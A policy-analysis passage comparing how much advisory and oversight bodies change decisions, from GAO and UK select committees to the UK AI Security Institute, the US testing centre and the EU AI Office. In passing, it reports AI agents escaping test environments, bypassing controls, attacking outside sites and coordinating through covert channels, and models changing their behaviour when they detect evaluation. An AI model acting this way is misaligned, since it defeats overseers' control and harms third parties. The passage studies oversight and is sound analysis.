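Before GAO claims a benefit, its staff must document a cause-and-effect link between its work and the benefit, and show that the agency or Congress has substantially completed the action that produced it. GAO relies mainly on outsiders, such as CBO or the agency concerned, to estimate the money saved. It claimed $62.7 billion in benefits for 2025, or about $68 for every dollar it cost. More than a quarter came from one case, in which the Small Business Administration tightened its checks on pandemic loans after GAO's advice and avoided $16.6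 billion in ineligible or fraudulent lending. The agency might have tightened some of those checks without GAO's advice, and the documented link cannot show how many.

GAO's success seems to come partly from persistence. In 2016 it recommended minimum opening hours for the call centres that serve student borrowers, because people on the west coast had trouble getting through. GAO was still checking when the Education Department set a standard in October 2024, long after most assessment offices would have stopped.

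Agencies can also agree with GAO and do little. GAO's recent report *Government Performance Management* examined whether four agencies held the yearly reviews of their goals that the law requires. It found that the State Department would not confirm any plan to hold one in 2026, yet the department agreed with GAO's recommendations, which included holding that year's review. The department may follow through, but its agreement alone is poor evidence that it will.

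### Select committees and the reply on AI

Committees in the UK Parliament rely on a weaker rule. By convention, the government is expected to answer their reports within two months, but there is no penalty for a late answer. The Environmental Audit Committee's inquiry *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2025) produced a report on 4 March 2026, and the committee published the government's reply on 11 June, more than five weeks after the two-month deadline. The delay over the 2022 climate report was longer despite a legal deadline, so legal deadlines do not always work better than conventional ones.

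The same convention applied to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee of MPs and peers published the report on 14 September and made 20 recommendations, including legal duties on AI developers (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). The government's reply was due on 14 November. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, complained that no reply had appeared. The letter's wording dates from November, so a reply could have come in the last days of that month. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also reports that the deadline passed "with no commitments".

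Ministers can answer a committee without telling it anything new. In May 2026 they responded to a House of Lords committee's report on AI and copyright. The committee's chair welcomed the response because it confirmed what the government had already announced in March, according to Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). The next such response on AI, to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), is due by 18 January 2027, two months after the report's publication. That report also raises the lack of legal powers to gain access to models.

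| Body | What its advice sets off | Deadline | Latest figures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Climate Change Committee** | Ministers answer its reports and explain departures on carbon budgets | 15 October, extendable | Good or moderate progress on 21 of 43 | An answer need not contain a plan |
| **CBO** | Budget limits that can block a bill | – | No recommendations to count | Congress can change the baseline |
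| **NTSB** | The Transportation Secretary adopts, partly adopts or refuses | 90 days | About 80% accepted, by its own past accounts | Companies owe no reply |
| **GAO** | Agencies report what they did, and GAO checks | 180 days | 77% carried out after five years | Agreement costs agencies little |
| **UK select committees** | The government is expected to reply | Two months | – | No penalty for lateness |

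These records do not show that a duty to respond raises influence, because nobody has compared the same adviser with and without one. The closest comparison is GAO, since Congress, unlike agencies, has no duty to answer it. Nearly 80% of the more than 1,150 matters GAO has raised with Congress since 2000 have closed, about the same as the share of its recommendations that agencies carry out. But a matter can close because events overtook it, so Congress has probably acted on a smaller share. Cases are more convincing when something has to happen next, such as a vote on a carbon budget or an objection on the Senate floor.

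### Why acceptance rates mislead

An acceptance rate measures how often decision-makers did what an adviser recommended, including what they would have done anyway:

influence = share carried out − share that would have happened anyway

Suppose a cautious body makes ten recommendations and the government carries out eight, seven of which it had already planned. A bolder body also makes ten, and the government carries out only four, none of which it had planned. The cautious body has the higher implementation rate, 80% against 40%, but it changed one decision while the bolder body changed four.

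Advisers who publish the share of their recommendations that is implemented have a reason to make cautious ones. GAO aims for 80% every year, and it could reach that target most easily by recommending what agencies already intend to do. There is no sign that GAO does this on purpose, but nobody could tell from the rate alone.

Implementation rates also depend on what counts as implementation. GAO's rate rose from 70% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, when it began giving agencies five years to act instead of four. GAO's past data suggest that the extra year adds about four points, more than half of the increase. The advice on call centres would still count as a failure, because the Education Department took eight years to act on it. According to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*, Congress and agencies had addressed 77% of its recommendations on duplicated programmes if partial action counts,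 and 72% if it does not.

A government can also accept recommendations and then do little about them. The Scottish Government accepted, wholly or partly, all 18 recommendations in the Climate Change Committee's 2025 report on Scotland. The committee's grades show good or moderate progress on ten of 18, though these may be from an earlier set. The grades, by contrast, can understate what ministers have done. The UK government removed some charges from electricity bills in 2025, but electricity still became more expensive relative to gas, and the committee judged the progress insufficient.

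A total also gives every recommendation equal weight. GAO partly corrects for this by listing priority recommendations and writing to agency heads about them. Legis1 reported that NASA made no progress in a year on four of these, including one on the transparency of costs in its Moon programme. Before publishing, an adviser could also ask officials what they already plan to do, and then report separately on the advice they resisted.

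### Whether the duty makes advisers political

Critics worry that a duty to answer advice draws the adviser into politics. A minister who must answer in public has a reason to press for milder advice or to appoint milder advisers, and the opposition gets an official yearly list of the government's failures. Bimber's argument about neutrality implies the same danger.

The Climate Change Committee's history gives this objection some support. After Labour won power in July 2024, the UK government's *Accelerating to net zero* used the committee's findings against the Conservatives, noting that credible plans had covered only a third of the cuts needed by 2030. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which both parties had once supported. The Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Zero sum game* (2026) concluded that the political consensus on climate "has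 broken down", but blamed a gas price shock and the cost of living rather than the Climate Change Committee or the duty to answer it.

Advisers without such duties are not safe either. Nobody had to answer OTA, and Congress still closed it.

The duty can also leave the choice of policy to politicians. The Climate Change Committee says it welcomes alternatives to the policies it recommends if they would cut emissions as much. CBO goes further and supplies only the estimate. Politicians will probably resent having to answer a measurement less than having to answer a policy proposal, although the argument over tax cuts shows that they will fight over measurements too when enough money is at stake.

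Secure appointments offer some protection against that pressure. GAO's head serves a 15-year term and cannot be reappointed, so has little to gain by pleasing the president or Congress. When the last term ended in December 2025, GAO's chief operating officer became acting head. An acting head who hopes for the permanent job has less protection, because the president must nominate them and the Senate must confirm them.

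## The UK AI Security Institute in operation

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied the most capable AI models since 2023, often before their release. It has no legal power over the companies that develop them. They can refuse to let it test anything, and neither companies nor ministers have to respond to it. Its record is therefore a good guide to how much an AI monitoring body can change through measurement and persuasion alone.

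### A research body inside government

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that they told him AI's abilities were accelerating. In November 2023 he announced an AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park.

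In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It was to focus on serious risks to security, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also told Parliament that the models themselves might be a source of danger, so AISI's work was not limited to misuse by criminals and hostile states.

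According to its website, AISI is still part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now works partly from the Cabinet Office and has a seat at the Cabinet table. In May 2026, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, Andy Burnham's predecessor as prime minister. None of the parliamentary offices has had that kind of access to a head of government. This access has the drawback that follows from Bimber's argument about advisers with a single client.

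Parliament has had to wait longer for AISI's attention. In July 2026 the Commons committee that covers business and technology asked to meet the institute. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that AISI had taken almost two months to reply and had then proposed a date in a parliamentary recess (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, appeared before the committee on 13 October alongside the Cabinet Office's most senior official (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026).

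The government calls AISI the best-funded and best-resourced institute of its kind in the world, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Its predecessor, a task force, started with £100 million in 2023. The autumn 2026 Budget added £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government has not said how much of that AISI will get, but even 1% would be ten times the direct costs POST once reported for a year.

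Despite its funding, AISI still pays less than the AI companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) nevertheless credits it with bringing top technical people into government. Keeping them may be harder. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, gave evidence at the October hearing as co-founder of another organisation, Resolution.

### Testing by invitation

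AISI's testers give a model tasks that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and record how far it gets. They also try to defeat the safeguards that should make it refuse. AISI publishes findings on individual models and a report on trends across them. It also gives away Inspect, its software for running such tests, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use. Every user of Inspect adopts some of AISI's ideas about how to test a model, a form of influence that citation counts would not capture.

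Developers provide the models voluntarily, and the arrangement has failed before. In 2024 the Commons science committee found that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley summit. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused access.

AISI's access to models had improved by the first half of 2026. A minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it.

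In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US agencies had tested them. An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems first, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and offered it only to some US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

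The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the White House dropped its request in October, 17 days after news of it broke. Such a gap would hardly have affected an office as slow as OTA, but for AISI it could cover the whole period in which a developer might still change a model before release. AISI did not cause the interruption, and neither it nor the British government had any legal means of ending it.

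### From a cyber finding to a minister's statement

AISI's work on cyberattacks has the clearest path into government. In April 2026 it tested Mythos and found the model substantially more capable of attacking computer systems than any it had tested before. On 15 April two ministers warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new models could do hacking work that once took rare expertise. When the trade body techUK reported on the letter in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), it mentioned AISI's finding.

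AISI's test probably made ministers more confident about sending the letter, because otherwise they would have had to rely on a company's description of its own product. But ministers might well have written to businesses without AISI, because techUK also linked the letter to the announcement of the new models' abilities, and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published his own warning at the same time. The test also attracted attention abroad. Kendall said many other countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

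In May AISI published a broader result, that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well above even that trend. If length doubles every five months, then after *m* months it has grown by a factor of

2^(*m*/5)

which is about 5 after one year and 28 after two.

Narayan cited this finding in a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). The statement was mainly about a series of incidents over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond their instructions. Some had bypassed technical controls or reached real computer systems outside their tests. In one case, hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days through a channel that nobody had meant them to use.

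The statement is good evidence that AISI shaped how a minister described the risk. The evidence that it changed what the government did is much weaker, because nearly every measure he listed was already under way:

- The Defence Investment Plan had committed £115 million to AI biosecurity and to a government team for responding to incidents involving AI agents.
- The NCSC had published advice on using agents safely in August.
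- A bill to strengthen the cyber defences of essential services was already in preparation.
- A £210 million plan for public services and a further £90 million for the wider economy were also in place.

The main new step was a promise to consider whether existing security rules should cover autonomous AI more fully, with AISI supplying evidence. The incidents are a better explanation for that promise than a finding published four months earlier. Parliament was also pressing for answers. On 4 September the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked Narayan in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

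One of the summer's incidents occurred during an AISI test with internet access, when an agent acted in ways its operators had not intended. AISI stopped the work, investigated and published the results. It has since begun to monitor tests as they run and to tighten limits on internet access. Publishing the failure probably helped its credibility. The incident was also part of AISI's contribution to the September statement.

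### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's most visible effect came from a letter. On 29 November, its two directors sent Burnham the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day he read passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers, and had AISI publish the letter.

The directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether it would reach what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with no human involvement. But they thought that prospect had come much closer in recent months. They also believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance beyond people's ability to oversee and control them.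 They saw "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

This was a judgement about where AI was heading rather than a test result. No experiment on an existing model can establish whether a future one will escape control, so readers had to trust the directors' expertise. Burnham evidently trusted it, since he told MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point.

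The announcement in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) contained several commitments. Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would rest on four principles:

- People keep control of AI and can step in when it goes wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
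- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and asked developers to work with the institute.

Some of these commitments fail the hoop test for the letter's influence because they came before it. At the hearing, Byrne noted that Burnham had already promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The £500 million was already in the Budget, and Narayan had described the cyber security bill in September. The Cabinet committee was new, but officials rarely set one up overnight, so Burnham had probably decided on it before the letter arrived. The task of drafting standards seems the most likely to have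 come from AISI, since AISI would do the work.

Burnham had other reasons to speak out. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and he thought AI had probably assisted it. He said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. On 28 November, the day before the letter, he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Byrne thought many of the principles came from his own committee's report, published less than a fortnight earlier. Byrne has an interest in saying so, but the report does cover incident reporting and independent checks.

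However, dating AISI's influence from 29 November may understate it. The government's announcement also refers to conversations between Burnham and AISI over the preceding days, and the letter may have put in writing advice that AISI had already given. Burnham's views seem to have changed during the year. Shortly before he took office in July, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* found that he and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. He then faced the summer's incidents, public warnings from researchers at Anthropic, the dispute over access and the attack on the pensions department, as well as receiving AISI's advice. Notes of AISI's earlier briefings, or drafts of his statement from before the attack, might show which mattered most.

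Burnham's announcement did not give AISI new powers. Developers would be asked to be transparent and offered testing, which is roughly what they had before. Narayan (2026) had been equally noncommittal about legislation in September, telling Byrne that the government was keeping the full range of interventions "under consideration".

### Effects on developers

AISI can also influence developers directly, by finding weaknesses while they can still fix them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-deployment tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. In September 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that they had strengthened safeguards after AISI's testers got round them. Such repairs are probably AISI's most reliable effect. They are a small burden for developers and spare them embarrassment, so neither side needs a law to require them. The companies' own testers might have found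 some of the same flaws, but perhaps not before release.

There seems to be no public case in which AISI's findings led a developer to delay or cancel a release, or to raise its own rating of a model's risk. Such cases may have gone unreported, since developers have little reason to advertise them. When AISI agrees with a company's rating, this helps confirm the rating but doesn't show that AISI changed it. To tell whether it did, an outsider would need to see the rating the company had planned before the test.

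The US government imposed the most dramatic restrictions on model releases in 2026. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. It could do this because Anthropic is an American company. A British testing body, however expert, has no comparable power over a developer.

The table uses the same grades as the case histories of older offices.

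| AISI's work | What followed | Best evidence of a link | Main rival explanation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test of Mythos, April 2026** | Ministers' letter to businesses | Close timing and the same subject | The model's announcement and the NCSC's own concern | Weak to moderate |
| **Trend in cyber tasks, May 2026** | Minister's statement, 7 September | The minister cited it | The summer's incidents; measures already under way | Strong for the description of risk, weak for action |
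| **Directors' letter, 29 November** | Prime minister's warning and commitments | He read it to MPs | The cyberattack, the MPs' report and earlier plans | Strong for the warning, weak for most commitments |
| **Tests of safeguards** | Developers' repairs | The developers' own accounts | Flaws the developers might have found themselves | Moderate |
| **Tests before release** | Delay or cancellation | None public | – | No known case |

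### The gaps the MPs identified

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth*, praised AISI's expertise but considered the system around it inadequate. Its central point was that AISI is not a regulator and depends on cooperation that developers can withdraw. Cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident. It also does not settle what happens if AISI considers a model dangerous and the developer disagrees.

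The committee named ten gaps, five of which concern what the authorities can find out. Britain has no legal right of access to models, no independent verification of developers' safety claims, no requirement for evidence of safety before release, no compulsory reporting of incidents and too little protection for whistleblowers. Three more gaps concern control over developers. The committee wanted stronger controls on training and on the use of models inside companies before release, a power to restrict or halt deployment, and better safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. The last two gaps are the lack of agreed definitions of harm and acceptable risk, and weak arrangements for liability and redress.

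The lack of a definition of acceptable risk may limit AISI's influence. The Congressional Budget Office's estimates matter because Congress has set limits that a bill can break. AISI can report that models complete tasks five times as long as a year ago, but no rule specifies what length is too long, so people have to argue again about whether to act after each finding. The committee thought the government should decide what risk is acceptable, informed by research and accountable to Parliament. On that view, AISI's role would be to supply measurements for the government's decision.

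The committee also doubted that any single law would be enough. It proposed combining targeted rules for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. The convention matters because American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already taken a similar view of domestic oversight in September, when it called for a new body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

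Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models (Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). When an MP suggested that voluntary commitments through AISI were insufficient, a minister pointed instead to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots (Westminster Brief).

### Whether legal powers would help

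The failures of 2024 and September 2026 are the first argument for a legal right of access. A less visible problem is that a body that needs a developer's goodwill to see its next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one. No public evidence suggests that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would have difficulty telling if it had.

A British law would not have solved the September dispute, though. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so there were no British sales to delay. A right of access would work best when a company wants British customers and its own government does not object. That probably covers many releases, but not necessarily the most dangerous models, which governments have the strongest reasons to keep in their own countries.

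Critics of compulsory access can point to the cooperation AISI now gets by consent. The blogger tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, calls it "the trusted partner to AI developers" for evaluating dangerous capabilities. A company that trusts its testers can show them an unfinished model, explain odd results and lend them its engineers. A law can require the company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to require candour by law. If a bad result could stop a launch worth billions, the company's lawyers would probably want to check everything AISI received and dispute the tests afterwards.

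Enforcement powers could make it harder or easier for AISI to keep its staff. AISI pays less than AI companies, so it has to rely on interesting research, public service and early access to new models to attract scientists. Some might leave if enforcement took up their time, but those who joined to study unreleased models might also leave if developers stopped supplying them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, call the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them.

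One answer is to give AISI a right to test and another body the power to act on the results. The NTSB works somewhat like this, since it can recommend changes but not order them. AISI's scientists could continue their research while a regulator handled penalties and appeals. Developers would lose less trust in AISI under this arrangement, but they would still lose some because they would know the regulator received its findings.

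Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access. It could help set standards for private testing firms, which the national accreditation service would certify, and it could research ways to verify what developers and AI agents are doing. They think AISI could act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. Their plan would make AISI useful even when developers deny it access, but would not help the government find out what an unreleased model could do.

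Access is not enough either. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model's weights may not reveal how it will act in use. Rost also borrows a three-part definition of accountability, in which an overseer can see what is going on, demand an explanation and impose consequences. AISI can see some of what is going on and can ask for an explanation, but it cannot impose consequences. A right of access would improve only what it can see.

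If access were compulsory, a company handing over an unreleased model could also reasonably ask how AISI would protect it from theft and contain it during tests. After the summer's incident, AISI would need a convincing answer.

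## The US centre, the EU AI Office and the international panels in operation

The European Union has the legal powers over AI developers that Britain's AISI lacks. The United States has only a small testing centre with no such powers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so the US government has other ways to influence them. Two international panels summarise published research for governments and do no testing. None of these bodies has a long record, but comparing them helps to separate the effects of legal powers, money and independence.

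### A testing centre close to the White House

The US centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, a division of the Commerce Department. Its third and current name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes President Trump's order that the executive branch replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The latest change of name probably follows from that order.

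CAISSI depends on developers' consent. Under Biden, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the centre and to follow guidelines on testing, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The centre has no legal power to demand a model or delay a release. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

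The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months. Since then the head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has also run the centre.

In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations. In one earlier evaluation, published in September 2025, the centre found that agents built on the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. But that finding suited an administration that wanted the world to buy American AI, so it is weak evidence that the centre would have published something equally damaging about an American model.

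In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could now alter or mute the centre's findings, including those on cyberattacks and biological weapons, to please the technology industry. Others argue that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy and has asked his science advisers for a report on risks, so at least some people near him might use the centre's work.

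Both sides may be right. AISI's directors also benefited from being close to Britain's prime minister, but he had them publish their letter, so others could judge it. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a CAISSI finding, and the account of the new arrangement comes from two people who spoke anonymously. But while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has muted its findings. Bimber's argument about advisers with a single client applies here too. Congress pays for the centre and could act as a second client, but its members don't see the findings and so can hardly defend them.

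The best evidence that the centre has changed a decision comes from OpenAI. In September 2025 the company reported that the centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the systems the agent was working on. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Developers made similar repairs after AISI's tests, and the evidence in both cases is about equally strong.

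The US government has made much bigger decisions about frontier models, such as blocking foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. No public evidence links CAISI's tests to that decision. If they did lead to it, the centre may have influenced developers more than any other testing body, though few people outside the government would know.

### An unpublished framework and an unfinished bill

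In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News reported that it had still not released the text as of 10 September. Later that month Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept to the pact.

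Parts of such a framework can reasonably be kept secret, because a developer that knows the test questions can train a model to pass them, and a detailed cyber test could help attackers. But this doesn't justify hiding who runs the tests, when they happen or what follows a bad result. Without those details, neither Congress nor the public can tell whether a company has broken its promise. The Associated Press contrasts this with road safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards.

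A bill in the House would put the centre into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, who also backs the bill to revive OTA, called that sum "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew that amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

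After the committee's vote, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. In November the centre still had its old budget, and its name differed from the one in the bill, so Congress had evidently not passed the bill by then. Like the OTA bill, it will lapse if it does not become law by 3 January 2027.

Even $20 million would be only about a quarter of AISI's budget, though $100 million would exceed it. Putting the centre into law would make it harder for a president to abolish, but would not guarantee it any money, as OTA's defunding shows. A law by itself also would not stop the White House from asking to see findings first.

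Obernolte has also drafted a wider bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan that would give the centre legal status and limit state AI laws. Kelley (2026) reported the draft in June in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Members of both parties support the centre, as the committee's vote showed, but combining its legal status with limits on state laws could lose the votes of members who want states to keep regulating AI.

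### How a warning becomes an order in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

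These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed other parts of the Act but not the powers over general-purpose models. The rules for certain high-risk AI systems will now start in December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products in August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

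The Commission uses these powers through its AI Office. A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the Office. The Commission chooses the members for their expertise, and they must be independent of AI developers. Under the Act, a warning from the panel can lead to an order in the following steps:

1. The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and give a contact at the developer.
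2. The Commission informs a board of the member states' representatives and may then use its powers to investigate.
3. It can demand documents and other information from the developer under Article 91. The panel can also ask it to demand information that the panel needs for its own work.
4. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the information is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can run the tests itself or appoint independent experts, including members of the panel. The developer must provide access, which can extend to source code.
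5. Before ordering anything, the Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.
6. Otherwise, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to meet its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. It can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concern.
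7. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules, refuses access, ignores an order or gives misleading answers. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This is more leverage than any office in the earlier comparison had, because a warning from scientists can lead directly to a compulsory test. But the Commission can decide not to investigate after an alert, so the consequences are less automatic than those of an adverse cost estimate from the US Congressional Budget Office.

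The Commission also doesn't have to wait for an alert from the panel, and it has started work without one. There seems to be no public record of the panel ever issuing one.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the news site Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice and how they monitor models after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques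 de sécurité*).

OpenAI and Anthropic were a more difficult test for the AI Office. During the summer, agents from both companies had broken out of testing environments and into other organisations' computers. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

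The Commission has therefore used the mildest of its powers. It does not appear to have compelled an evaluation, ordered a change or fined anyone under these rules. Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did have access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. It is unclear whether the threat of compulsion helped ENISA get that access.

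Two incidents allow a rough comparison of reporting before and after the Commission's enforcement powers began. In May OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software. OpenAI did not submit the required report. The duty to report serious incidents already applied, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it. After the powers began, OpenAI reported a different incident, in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received that report.

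The evidence that the threat of fines improved reporting is weak. OpenAI had publicly admitted the wiki incident two days before the Commission's statement, so it had little left to hide. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, and OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. Despite the new powers, OpenAI also did not report the RubyGems attack before outside researchers revealed it on 11 September.

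Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports his complaint and describes new channels that could make the Office less dependent on developers. Anyone can now file a complaint, companies that build on a model can report its developer, and people who work with developers can pass on information in confidence.

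The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person for each company that received questions about copyright. OTA had about 200 staff and never had to test a product or defend a fine in court. Benifei wants the Commission to give the Office more political support, money and technical expertise.

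A shortage of staff weakens the threat of fines as well as the testing. Before taking a risk, a developer might estimate

expected fine = chance of a fine × size of the fine

The maximum fine for a large company is 3% of a year's sales, or about 11 days' worth. If the company puts its chance of paying the maximum at one in ten (an invented figure), the expected fine is about one day's sales. A developer racing its rivals might well accept that to avoid delaying a model by a month. Hiring more investigators would raise the chance of a fine without changing the law. Losing access to the European market would cost far more than a fine, so an order under Article 93 is the more serious threat, if developers believe the Commission would use it.

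### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The summer's incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law that extra staff could not fill. The agents escaped during tests, and the Act exempts research. The Commission insists that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Some lawyers doubt that those duties cover a model that no one in Europe can yet buy or use.

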